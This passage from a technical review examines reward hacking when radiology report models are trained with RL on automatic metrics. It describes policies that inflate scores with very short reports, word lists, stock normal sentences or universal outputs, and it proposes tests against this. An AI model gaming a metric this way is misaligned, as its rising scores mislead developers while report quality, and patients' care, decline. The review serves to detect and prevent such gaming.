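| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 61.6 | 33.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 33.7 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 23.5 |

Using RadCliQ, BERTScore or GLEU as the reward improved every measure. Using RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length, about three short sentences, and lowered every measure except RadGraph F1 itself. RadGraph F1 rose by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.9 to 6.8 under the other three rewards, partly because Gundersen and colleagues rewarded a "complete" version of the score and reported a "partial" one, which is more lenient about relations between entities. A developer who looked only at the rewarded score would have seen an improvement.

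Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, argue that RadGraph F1 rewards incoherent lists of medical words because it looks for entities and relations and does not check grammar. In their example, the reference describes clear lungs, a normal heart size and intact bony structures. A readable candidate that calls the cardiac silhouette "unremarkable" scores 0.500, while a jumble that repeats "lungs", "clear", "heart size", "normal" and "bony structures" scores 0.750. BLEU correctly ranks the readable candidate higher, at 0.167 against 0.029.

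Training on F1 can remove specific descriptions and add common words, because adding an entity raises the expected score only if its chance of matching the reference is more than half the current F1. Suppose a reference has 10 entities and a candidate has 4, of which 3 match. Counting entities alone, F1 is 6/14, or 0.43, so the threshold for an added entity is about 0.21. A careful description of an unusual finding may contain five entities, each with a 10 per cent chance of matching the radiologist's exact wording. Including it lowers the expected F1 to about 0.37. Adding five words that appear in most reports, each with a 60 per cent chance of matching, would instead raise it from 0.43 to about 0.63.

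Which of these dominates probably depends on the version of the score. If relations must match too, a bare list earns little credit, and the safest choice is a few stock sentences that radiologists often repeat word for word. Adding likely words carries little risk if single entities earn credit on their own. The use of stock sentences fits the fall in RadVLM's CheXbert scores, since such sentences mostly describe normal findings, but Gundersen and colleagues published no analysis of the short reports to confirm this explanation.

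Guo and colleagues do not say that a trained model wrote the jumbled text in their example. When they trained with RadGraph F1 as the reward, other scores improved slightly. BLEU-4 rose from 0.118 to 0.123, and F1 on labels from CheXpert, an older relative of CheXbert, rose from 0.474 to 0.480. With BLEU-4 as the reward, the two scores rose to 0.143 and 0.506. RadGraph F1 was therefore a weak reward in their experiment, but a harmful one in RadVLM's. Differences in setup could explain this. Guo and colleagues used a KL penalty several times stronger and trained only on references of at least 30 tokens, which lowers the reward for very short reports.

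They favour BLEU-4 partly for its stability. CheXpert F1 varied so much between candidates for the same X-ray that using it as a reward made training collapse early. They also sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation X-rays and compared the advantages that BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 would assign. The two metrics agreed on whether to push a report up or down 75.6 per cent of the time before training and 80.5 per cent after. The same report scored highest on both metrics for 61.9 per cent of X-rays before training and 78.2 per cent after. This second increase may overstate the improvement, because training tends to make a model's samples more alike, and identical reports tie on both metrics. Even after training, BLEU-4 pushes about one report in five in the opposite direction from CheXpert F1, which itself only compares a report's clinical labels with those of the reference.

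### Outputs that ignore the input

A policy can also earn a good score without using its input. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) documents an extreme case. Yan, Wang and colleagues trained translation models to maximise various metrics, including BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to score a candidate translation against a reference. Training produced single outputs that BLEURT scored highly against almost any reference, even those with an entirely different meaning. BARTScore, another metric based on a language model, had the same weakness.

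BLEURT had generally agreed with human judgments better than word-overlap metrics did, but it had learned to judge the kinds of translation in its training data. Its score doesn't have to depend on how the two texts compare, so a single sentence could score well against many unrelated references. BLEU can't fail this way on varied text, because one sentence can't share many word sequences with thousands of unrelated references. Yan and colleagues made training more robust by adding word-level constraints.

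Chest X-ray reports are much less varied, so a fixed text can score fairly well even on word overlap. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that converge on a generic statement that the X-ray shows no abnormality. In its experiments, a 3-billion-parameter general model trained directly with GRPO, without SFT on X-rays, had a macro CheXbert F1 of 0.097 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.334 for a model trained with SFT alone.

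GRPO's comparison within a group makes this outcome more likely. On a normal X-ray, candidates that say "no abnormality" score higher than those that invent a finding, so training makes the phrase more common. On an abnormal X-ray, a weak model may write eight reports that all miss the abnormality. If they all score the same, each has an advantage of zero, so they do nothing to make the phrase less common. Normal X-rays then influence training more than abnormal ones, even if the archive contains equal numbers of both.

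Such ties are common when the reward is coarse. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that all eight candidates had the same score for 35.5 per cent of X-rays when CheXbert F1 was the main reward. They reduced the share to 16.9 per cent by favouring X-rays on which the starting model's reports disagreed about the findings.

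### Selection and rare errors

A simple model shows how a metric can correlate well with expert judgments and still fail as a reward. Suppose the quality of a starting policy's reports has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the metric's score is the quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.89. If one report in 1,000 contains a flaw that the metric wrongly rewards, giving it a quality of −3 but a score of 6, the correlation falls only to 0.86. A validation set of 200 reports, the size of ReXVal, would have about a four-in-five chance of containing no flawed report.

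If a developer picks the highest-scoring of four reports, as in CheXalign, a flawed report is among them only 0.4 per cent of the time, and the average quality of the chosen report is about 0.9. With 1,000 reports, a flawed one is among them 63 per cent of the time and is then nearly always chosen, so the average quality falls to about −0.8, worse than that of a report picked at random.

Ordinary random error is less dangerous than flawed reports that score very high. Random error makes the winning score too optimistic, but without flawed reports, the winner's expected quality in this model would still rise with the number of candidates. Quality falls when very high scores come mainly from bad outputs, which can be so rare at the start that an evaluation never includes them.

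Building on this point, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) in *Correlated Proxies* call a score a proxy if it correlates with true quality on the outputs of a starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves true quality lower than it was under that policy. A proxy can still be inaccurate on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces, so the correlation can guarantee less the further training moves the policy.

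To state their result simply, rescale the score $S$ and the quality $Q$ so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting policy's outputs. If their correlation there is $r$, the score can be written as

$$S = r\,Q + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;Z$$

where $Z$ is the part of the score unrelated to quality on those outputs. Training can raise $S$ by raising either $Q$ or $Z$. The most by which a new policy $\pi$ can raise the average of $Z$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Rearranging gives a minimum for the new average quality:

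$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right)$$

If the score rises by more than the second term, quality must have improved. If the policy has moved so far that the second term is larger than the rise, the bound no longer rules out a fall in quality. The policy can move further before this happens if the correlation is higher, but there is a limit for any correlation below 1.

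In the agreement studies of radiology metrics, GREEN's correlation of 0.700 with admissibility came from reports by MedGemma, and the ReXVal figures came from reports written by radiologists. Neither set came from the starting policy of RadVLM or CheXagent, or from those policies after training on a metric. These studies can show that a metric is poor, but a good result doesn't show how far a policy can safely be trained on that metric.

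### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early and influential study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect of increasing optimisation. The experiments needed judgements of an enormous number of outputs, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against those models, and tracked the gold score.

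They expressed the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found that the gain in the gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The left-hand curve applies to choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs (best-of-$n$), and the right-hand one to reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and reward model. In both cases the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the score used for training keeps rising. The peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models generally allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined.

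The shape applies more widely than the numbers. The gold model was only a substitute for people, and the learned reward models differ from BLEU or GREEN. A developer can't look up $a$ and $b$ for a radiology metric, and estimating them would require expert judgements at several points in training.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, so it should delay the decline. We can calculate the delay exactly in the simple model with one flawed report in 1,000, because the best policy under the penalty is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(S/\beta)$. The table gives score and quality on the model's original scale.

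| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Share of flawed reports | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 4% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 18% | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 6.35 | 93% | 5.76 | −2.65 |

The average score rises in every row, but quality peaks near $\beta = 1.5$, and the score alone doesn't show where the peak is. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.19 standard deviations at $\beta = 1.5$. It does not guarantee any gain at $\beta = 1$, although quality there is still slightly above its starting value.

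A small KL divergence guarantees that average quality hasn't changed much. If quality lies on a scale from 0 to 1, its average can't change by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore rules out a loss or gain of more than 0.1. Once the divergence reaches 2, the limit rules out nothing, because it covers the whole scale.

A penalty also discourages divergence from the starting policy without setting a fixed limit on it. The best policy under the penalized objective must do at least as well on it as the starting policy, so its divergence can't exceed the rise in the score divided by $\beta$. With a score between 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.01, the divergence could be as high as 100. By comparison, choosing the best of four reports produces a divergence of at most 0.64, and choosing the best of 1,000 at most 5.9. GRPO software usually averages the penalty over tokens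 and rescales the scores, so its $\beta$ is not directly comparable, but a small value can still allow a large divergence. Gundersen and colleagues used 0.01, and the reports still shrank to 93 characters under RadGraph F1.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance from the initial policy, a KL penalty raised the training score but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training earlier. This result may depend on their settings, but it is consistent with the design of the penalty, which restrains useful and harmful changes in probability alike.

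Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead, which rises much more than the KL divergence when a very rare output becomes common. If a policy goes from writing flawed reports one time in 1,000 to writing them every time, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. In their experiments, which included training a language model on a learned reward, the chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty. But neither penalty does much to stop training from reinforcing an error that the starting policy already makes often, because making a common output slightly more common hardly changes either measure.

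### Combining metrics

A combined reward is harder to exploit when text that inflates one component lowers another. RadCliQ includes RadGraph F1, but it also has BERTScore and CheXbert components, which score worse when a report drops most of its content. That probably explains why training with RadCliQ improved RadVLM, while training with RadGraph F1 alone damaged it. RadCliQ still shortened RadVLM's reports by 17 per cent. The general model Qwen3-VL also began to write shorter reports after a few training steps with this reward, a change that Gundersen and colleagues attribute to RadCliQ discouraging unwanted statements.

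RadVLM's results do not show that combined metrics are better than a good single metric. BERTScore and GLEU, which have no clinical component, produced higher macro CheXbert F1 and GREEN scores than RadCliQ did. Gundersen and colleagues caution that the longer reports may explain some of the difference in GREEN scores. Using GREEN itself as a reward would require further precautions, because training can produce wording that raises a language-model grader's score without making the report more accurate.

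Zhang and colleagues combined RadGraph F1, micro CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore with equal weights. On a small archive from Indiana University, training without the CheXbert component lowered macro CheXbert F1 from 5.3 to 3.6 per cent, while training with it raised the score to 6.1 per cent. With a bonus for rare conditions added, the score was 5.5 per cent, so more components did not always help. All these scores are very low, and differences of a point or two on a test set of 590 studies are weak evidence.

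Zhang and colleagues also changed the training procedure in two ways. First, they used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes two divisions. Standard GRPO divides each candidate's contribution to the update by its length, so a long, wrong report is penalized less per word than a short, wrong one. It also divides by the spread of the scores, which magnifies small differences between nearly tied candidates. Second, they added edited reports after sampling. The policy writes five reports, and software makes an edited copy of each by replacing a wrong sentence with one from the reference, deleting it, or adding a missing finding. This gives the policy a better report to learn from even when all five originals are wrong.

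The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR with the combined reward.

| Training | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | RaTEScore | GREEN (not in the reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.543 | 0.358 |
| GRPO only | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.407 | 0.268 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.350 |
| SFT, then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.546 | 0.363 |
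| SFT, then Dr. GRPO with edits | 0.559 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.383 |

After SFT, standard GRPO lowered GREEN and both CheXbert scores despite the combined reward, while Dr. GRPO raised them. Some of the damage blamed on a metric may therefore come from the training algorithm. Edits improved four of the five scores, including GREEN, but RadGraph F1 fell below its post-SFT level even though it was part of the reward. Training on a summed reward can improve one component at the expense of another, and this tradeoff is not visible in the total.

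The edits also had to be small. When Zhang and colleagues replaced whole reports instead of single sentences, training became unstable and GREEN fell to 0.311. But sentence edits delete findings that the reference omits, treating them as false. Combining metrics doesn't solve this problem, because every metric compares the report with the same reference.

### Changing the reward during training

Two objectives can conflict when a single reward combines them from the start. Lu and colleagues wanted reports with accurate CheXbert labels and wording close to the radiologists'. They first trained on CheXbert F1 alone, then added BLEU-2 with a weight of 0.25. They compared this schedule with training only on F1 and with training on the mixture throughout.

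| Reward | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| CheXbert F1 throughout | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| CheXbert F1 and BLEU-2 throughout | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| CheXbert F1, then both | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training only on labels halved BLEU-4, which suggests the writing had moved away from normal reports. Adding BLEU-2 later restored BLEU-4 without reducing the label score. This recovery is larger and more convincing than the difference in F1 between 0.510 and 0.516, which is too small to support a general rule about the order of rewards, particularly from single runs.

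Training in two phases does not protect against weaknesses in CheXbert itself. Lu and colleagues used CheXbert to select the training X-rays, score the reports, choose which words to weight more heavily in training, and evaluate the result. With 20 per cent of the training data, their full method beat plain GRPO on CheXbert F1 (0.516 against 0.502) but did worse on two metrics that were not rewarded, GREEN (0.258 against 0.278) and RadGraph F1 (0.231 against 0.262). With all the training data and no selection of X-rays, weighting important words more heavily improved all three scores. A gain in CheXbert F1 is therefore not enough to conclude that the reports also improved on the other metrics.

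### Resetting the policy

The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the frozen copy, and it can come to dominate training. To counter this, Guo and colleagues replaced both the frozen copy and the current policy every three passes through the training data with the version that had scored best on validation X-rays, which returned the KL divergence to zero. They also weakened the penalty for reports that scored above the group average, especially if the frozen copy's predictions had been uncertain, and strengthened it for reports that scored below the average.

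| Version | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| Full method | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| Same KL penalty for every report | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| No resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |

Without resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps, and without the KL penalty the rewards fell towards zero much earlier. Both are failures of stability. When a model overoptimises a metric, the reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the reward will notice a collapse but not exploitation.

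Resets help against exploitation only if the validation score detects it. Guo and colleagues' validation score averages several word-overlap metrics, including the BLEU-4 score used as the reward, and adds RadGraph F1 at a tenth of its value. If training finds a style that inflates all of these, the exploiting policy becomes the new starting point, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to it. Repeated resets also let the policy move further from the original SFT model than a single penalty would, because each penalty applies only to the distance from the latest reset.

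## How to test a metric used as a reward

A validation score that shares components with the reward can miss exploitation of that reward. A developer therefore needs other evidence, eventually including radiologists' judgments, to tell whether training with a metric improves reports. The table lists the main checks in roughly the order a developer would run them. The first two come before training, when it is still easy to choose another metric.

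| Check | When | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on reports for the same X-ray | Before training | Rarely measured; its importance is an inference from how DPO and GRPO work |
| Inserted errors | Before training | Established for evaluation metrics |
| Expert comparison on the trained model's reports, by subgroup and hospital | During and after training | An inference from the evidence on overoptimisation |
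| Length, repetition and held-out metrics | Throughout training | Established |
| Correction of metric scores with expert labels | After training | Established in statistics; its use here is an inference |
| Blinded reader study | Before clinical use | Established, but rare and small for models trained this way |

### Agreement on reports for the same X-ray

DPO and GRPO compare only candidates for the same input, so the first thing to measure is *within-case agreement*, which is how often the metric and an expert agree on which of two reports on the same X-ray is better. A correlation across patients can't replace it, because some X-rays are much harder than others.

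Suppose the quality of a report is the sum of two parts. One depends on how easy the X-ray is and has a variance of 4. The other differs between reports on the same X-ray and has a variance of 1. A metric that measures the first part exactly but replaces the second with unrelated noise of the same variance has a correlation with quality of 4/5, or 0.8, across all reports. If a researcher first averages ten reports per X-ray, the correlation rises to 4/4.1, or about 0.98. But the metric ranks reports on the same X-ray at random, so a model would learn nothing from being trained on it.

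GREEN's correlation of 0.700 with radiologists' judgements in the CLARITY study is an average of this kind. A researcher could calculate the missing figure from the same annotations. Each X-ray has ten reports and therefore 45 pairs. For every pair with one admissible and one inadmissible report, the researcher could check which one GREEN scored higher. Kontogeorgis and colleagues plan to release the annotations when their paper is published.

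Other validation studies have the same gap. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a metric in which a language model weights each error by its clinical consequences. The paper reports correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 (Kendall's tau) with ReXVal's error counts. Each correlation covers 50 reports on 50 different X-rays, so none of them compares two reports on the same X-ray.

Their second dataset, RadPref, is closer to what a developer needs. It has 100 cases, each with a reference and two candidates, and three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 to 5. Of the metrics tested, CRIMSON had the strongest correlation between the difference in the two candidates' scores and the difference in their ratings. However, the candidates came from different sources, including a report-writing model, random reports from the archive and deliberately edited texts. A random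 report is easy to tell from a good one, but training requires ranking several samples from one model. The radiologists also rated the candidates against the reference, not the image.

A simple model shows what a within-case correlation means for training. If quality and metric score follow a joint normal distribution among reports on one X-ray, with correlation $r$, the probability that the metric puts two random reports in the right order is

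$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring of four reports, as CheXalign does, improves the odds that the higher-scoring report is the better one. The highest and lowest of four random draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap in quality between the two selected reports is $2.06\,r$ standard deviations.

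| Within-case correlation | Two random reports in the right order | Best and worst of four in the right order | Expected quality gap, best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% | 1.03 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 89% | 1.44 |

The second column matters more for GRPO, which learns from every candidate in a group, and the third matters more for CheXalign's version of DPO. The gaps in the last column are in standard deviations of quality among reports on one X-ray. If a model's four reports are almost equally good, even a gap of 1.44 is clinically trivial. The quality of real reports also departs from a normal distribution, because a rare serious error can make one report far worse than the rest.

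The best direct evidence on GREEN is a small preference test that Ostmeier and colleagues ran partly to assess it as a source of preference labels. GREEN agreed with two radiologists on 62 per cent of pairs, which corresponds to a within-case correlation of about 0.37. The confidence interval of 49 to 75 per cent corresponds to correlations from −0.03 to 0.71, so the test can't distinguish a metric that performs at chance from one that would be very useful. With 400 pairs, the interval would shrink to about 5 points either side of the estimate. At two minutes per pair, one radiologist could label them in about 13 hours, a trivial amount of work compared with labelling the training data.

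Even an excellent metric will disagree with radiologists fairly often, because radiologists make mistakes too. Suppose a radiologist's judgements have a correlation of 0.7 with the true quality of reports on one X-ray, and a metric does equally well but makes independent errors. The correlation between the two is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they agree on only 66 per cent of pairs. Two equally good radiologists would agree no more often. At least two radiologists should judge the same pairs, so that the developer can compare how often the metric agrees with a radiologist and how often the radiologists agree with each other. Ostmeier and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the radiologists agreed. These were probably easier, so GREEN's agreement over all pairs might be lower.

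The pairs should come from the model that is about to be trained, with the same sampling settings as in training. Developers should report the share of ties separately from the accuracy on the other pairs. Counting ties as errors makes a coarse metric look worse than it is, while dropping them hides how often the metric gives both outputs the same score.

### Inserted errors

A test on natural reports measures overall agreement but contains few examples of any one error. To find out which errors a metric misses, researchers take a real report, change one fact and compare the scores. For chest X-rays, the most important changes are a reversed negation, the wrong side, the wrong severity and an invented finding.

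Li and colleagues tested harmless and harmful versions of each type of change. The next table gives GREEN's average scores by type, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first four rows use ten pairs per cell and the last uses forty.

| Type of change | Harmful version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 66.6 | 78.2 |
| Negation | 80.6 | 82.5 |
| Size or distance | 83.9 | 90.0 |
| Severity | 74.0 | 60.0 |
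| Invented statements | 79.6 | 66.6 |

GREEN correctly penalised harmful changes of location more than harmless ones, but for severity and invented statements it penalised the harmless changes more. The shorter text in the harmless pairs may account for part of this reversal. But the text was shorter for every type of change, so length doesn't easily explain why the order reversed for only some types. Chance might explain it, since each cell has only ten pairs.

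A developer can avoid the problem by writing all versions from the same reference and keeping the unchanged text identical. One version contains a harmless rewording, and each of the others contains a single error. The developer then measures the share of references for which the harmless version scores higher than each faulty one. The test has the same form as training, which also compares several texts with one reference.

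Baharoon and colleagues' RadJudge tests metrics on 30 cases in ten categories. Three cardiothoracic radiologists had to agree on how to rank the candidate reports in each case. A metric passes a case if it gives the same ranking, or if it scores two candidates within 0.01 of each other when the radiologists consider them equivalent. GREEN passed 10 cases, RadCliQ, RaTEScore and CheXbert passed 8 each, BERTScore 6, RadGraph 5, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2. GREEN passed all three cases on location, but none of the three on false findings or the three on ranking errors by clinical importance.

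CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, but its developers wrote them to test the principles they had built it on. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would do as well on someone else's cases. The other metrics' totals also depend on which situations the developers chose.

The penalty should increase with the harm an error could do. Testing this requires a scale of harm, such as the one CRIMSON's developers drew up with cardiothoracic radiologists. An urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs), has a weight of 1. A finding that changes treatment but isn't urgent has a weight of 0.5, a finding that is only worth recording has 0.25, and an expected age-related change has 0. The patient's age and the reason for the X-ray can change the weight. For example, calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight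 of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

Suppose a reference lists a tension pneumothorax (weight 1), a moderate effusion (0.5) and a correctly placed tube (0.25), for a total of 1.75. A candidate that omits only the pneumothorax scores 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. Omitting only the effusion gives 0.71, and omitting only the tube gives 0.86. GREEN would score all three candidates 0.67 if its grader counted each omission as significant.

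A harm scale can have its own faults. CRIMSON gives partial credit to a finding with a wrong detail. If a finding of weight $w$ has one significant error of detail, its credit is multiplied by $w/(w+0.5)$. A candidate that puts the tension pneumothorax on the wrong side therefore keeps two-thirds of the credit for it and scores 0.81, more than the candidate that missed the effusion. A doctor who acted on that report could put a needle into the wrong side of the chest. Baharoon and colleagues justify partial credit by arguing that a partly correct finding still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This is reasonable if a radiologist checks every draft against the image, but not if the report goes straight to the treating doctor. A developer has to choose a scale that suits the intended use before testing the metric.

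CRIMSON's rules also help in writing the test cases. They count a difference in lung nodule size as significant if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger ones. Changing a nodule's reported size from 10 mm to 12 mm would therefore be a harmless edit, while changing it to 16 mm would be a harmful one.

The same method can reveal known exploits before a model learns them in training. A developer can repeat two correct sentences, reduce a report to a list of medical terms, or replace it with a stock normal report, then check whether the score rises. These tests don't require a radiologist, and a metric that fails them is unlikely to stay reliable over hundreds of training updates.

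### Expert comparison after training

Passing both tests shows that a metric works on the starting model's reports and on errors that someone thought to insert. Training changes the reports, so the developer should repeat the within-case comparison on samples from the trained model, and ideally from one or two intermediate versions. If agreement was 70 per cent at the start and 55 per cent halfway through, the metric has stopped being useful, even if its average score is still rising.

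A metric's agreement with human judgement can fall even when the model isn't exploiting the metric. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of 1,455 answers in general question answering. Nearly all answers that scored above 0.5 were correct, but about three-quarters of the correct answers scored below 0.5. The metric could identify many bad answers but was poor at judging good ones. A metric like this is most useful at the start of training, when many outputs are bad, and becomes less useful as the model improves.

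The correlation between metric and human judgement also varied considerably between systems, and was higher for those that copied much of their answer from the source text. Chaganty and colleagues cite other work in which dialogue metrics correlated with human ratings at up to 0.35 in one domain and less than 0.16 in another. A correlation measured on one model or at one hospital may not hold elsewhere.

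A training metric can also score a trained model too low, as Vosoughi and colleagues found with their checklist model. During training, one language model used each checklist to judge whether a report sentence was correct. After a development run, they applied a second language model and a fixed rule to the same checklists.

| Reader of the checklists | Change in ability to tell true sentences from false | Change in true sentences wrongly rejected |
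|---|---|---|
| The judge used in training | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| A second language model | +10.1 | −0.4 |
| A fixed rule | +9.7 | −0.8 |

The changes are in percentage points. According to the training judge, the model improved a little but caused many more false rejections. The other two readers found a larger improvement and no such increase. The comparison used only 238 pairs, and the researchers analysed the differences between readers after seeing the results. Still, a developer who relied on the training judge alone might have abandoned a useful run.

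The developer should ask experts whether the metric still ranks the trained model's reports correctly, which determines whether more training is sensible. The developer should also ask whether they prefer these reports to those the same model wrote before training. If the metric's average has risen but experts see no improvement, training has probably exploited the metric.

A random sample may miss rare exploits, so a radiologist should also read the highest-scoring reports. If a flaw occurs in one report in 1,000 and raises the score sharply, the top ten of several thousand reports should include some examples. These reports are not representative, so the developer must exclude them from any estimate of average quality.

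Averages can also hide failures in particular groups. Most chest X-ray archives contain many normal or nearly normal studies, and a metric can do well on those while misjudging patients with several conditions, rare findings or medical devices. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the data or the metric may also contain biases related to race, sex or other characteristics, which their study did not examine. To distinguish 75 per cent agreement in one group from 60 per cent in another, with the usual 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about 150 pairs in each group. With only 50 pairs per group, the study would often miss that difference.

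Hospitals differ in their patients and their reporting habits. MIMIC-CXR's patients came through an emergency department, whereas CheXpert Plus covers inpatients and outpatients. Hein and colleagues tested their models on both, but used only automatic scores on CheXpert Plus. Since those scores also depend on each hospital's reference reports, a difference in scores between hospitals may come from the model, the metric or the references. Expert judgements of a sample from each hospital can separate the model's effect from those of the metric and the references.

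### Length, repetition and held-out metrics

At every evaluation during training, a developer can easily measure the average length of reports relative to the references and the share of sentences that repeat an earlier one. These measurements would have shown that CheXagent's reports had grown to 140 words and RadVLM's had shrunk to 93 characters well before a radiologist saw a report.

The developer must measure the trained model's outputs, because the training data is a poor guide to how they will change. For CheXagent-2, the reports chosen using GREEN were 19.3 per cent longer than the rejected ones, a much wider gap than for CheXagent. Yet when plain GREEN was used to select the training settings, DPO lengthened CheXagent-2's reports far less than CheXagent's.

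Developers usually check the content of reports with *held-out metrics*, which they use for evaluation but not for training. These metrics can provide a useful warning, as they did when Gundersen and colleagues rewarded RadVLM with RadGraph F1 alone. But a rise in held-out metrics is much weaker evidence of improvement than a fall is of damage.

Metrics tend to make the same errors because they use the same references and often share components, as RadCliQ and BERTScore do. They can also share biases from training. GREEN's grader was trained on GPT-4's answers and the open version of CRIMSON on GPT-5's, so both may have inherited biases common to OpenAI's models.

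A held-out metric can overstate improvement if it shares errors with the reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: true quality, an error it shares with the held-out metric, and an error of its own. The held-out metric is the sum of the same quality, the same shared error and a separate error. If all the parts are normally distributed, training with a KL penalty raises each part of the reward equally. When true quality rises by 1, the reward rises by 3 and the held-out metric by 2. Half of the held-out gain then comes from the shared error, even though the developer never trained on that metric. If the two metrics shared no errors, the held-out metric would rise by 1, matching the true improvement.

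CheXalign used GREEN to select its training pairs. Hein and colleagues recognised that this might inflate gains on GREEN, so they used CheXbert F1 as their main evidence and called it a "silver-standard" approximation of radiologists' judgement. CheXbert F1 was not the training metric, but it depends on the same references as GREEN, and in the CLARITY study it had no positive relationship with radiologists' judgements.

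Some gains may not come from the metric's choices. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) tests a variant of DPO with a random element and finds small improvements on several automatic scores. For one model trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert similarity rose from 0.381 to 0.409, and RadCliQ, inverted so that higher is better, rose from 0.779 to 0.799. BLEU hardly changed. A control run that uses the same pairs of reports but picks the chosen report in each pair by coin toss would help to separate such effects from the value of the metric. Only the gain beyond this control can be due to the metric's ranking.

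### Correcting metric scores with a few expert labels

A developer who has thousands of metric scores and a few hundred expert judgements doesn't have to choose between them. Chaganty and colleagues combine the two with *control variates*, a standard statistical technique for making an estimate more precise. In a form equivalent to theirs, the estimate of a model's average quality is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y}_n + b\,(\bar{m}_N - \bar{m}_n)$$

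Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the average expert score on a random sample of $n$ reports, $\bar{m}_n$ is the average metric score on those reports, and $\bar{m}_N$ is the average metric score on all $N$ reports. The slope $b$ is how much expert scores rise for each unit of the metric within the sample.

Suppose a trained model writes 3,000 reports with an average GREEN score of 0.42. Radiologists read 200 of them, chosen at random, and find 45 per cent acceptable. Those 200 average 0.40, which is 0.02 below the full set. If the slope is 0.9 percentage points per 0.01 of GREEN score, the corrected estimate for all 3,000 reports is 45 + 0.9 × 2 = 46.8 per cent.

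The correction works even if the metric is biased. If the model has learned to inflate its GREEN scores by repeating itself, both GREEN averages rise by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. If the metric is useless, the slope is near zero and the estimate is close to the experts' average. The sample must be random, and the developer needs metric scores for many more reports than the experts read. Estimating the slope from the same sample adds a small bias, which soon becomes negligible as the sample grows.

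The number of labels saved depends on two quantities. One is $\rho$, the correlation between the metric and the average judgement of many experts. The other is $\gamma$, the variance caused by inconsistency among experts divided by the variance of true quality. Chaganty and colleagues show that the correction reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

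The table shows how many labels a developer would need to match the precision of 500 expert labels without a metric.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Perfectly consistent experts ($\gamma = 0$) | Expert noise as large as the true differences ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 455 | 478 |
| 0.7 | 255 | 378 |

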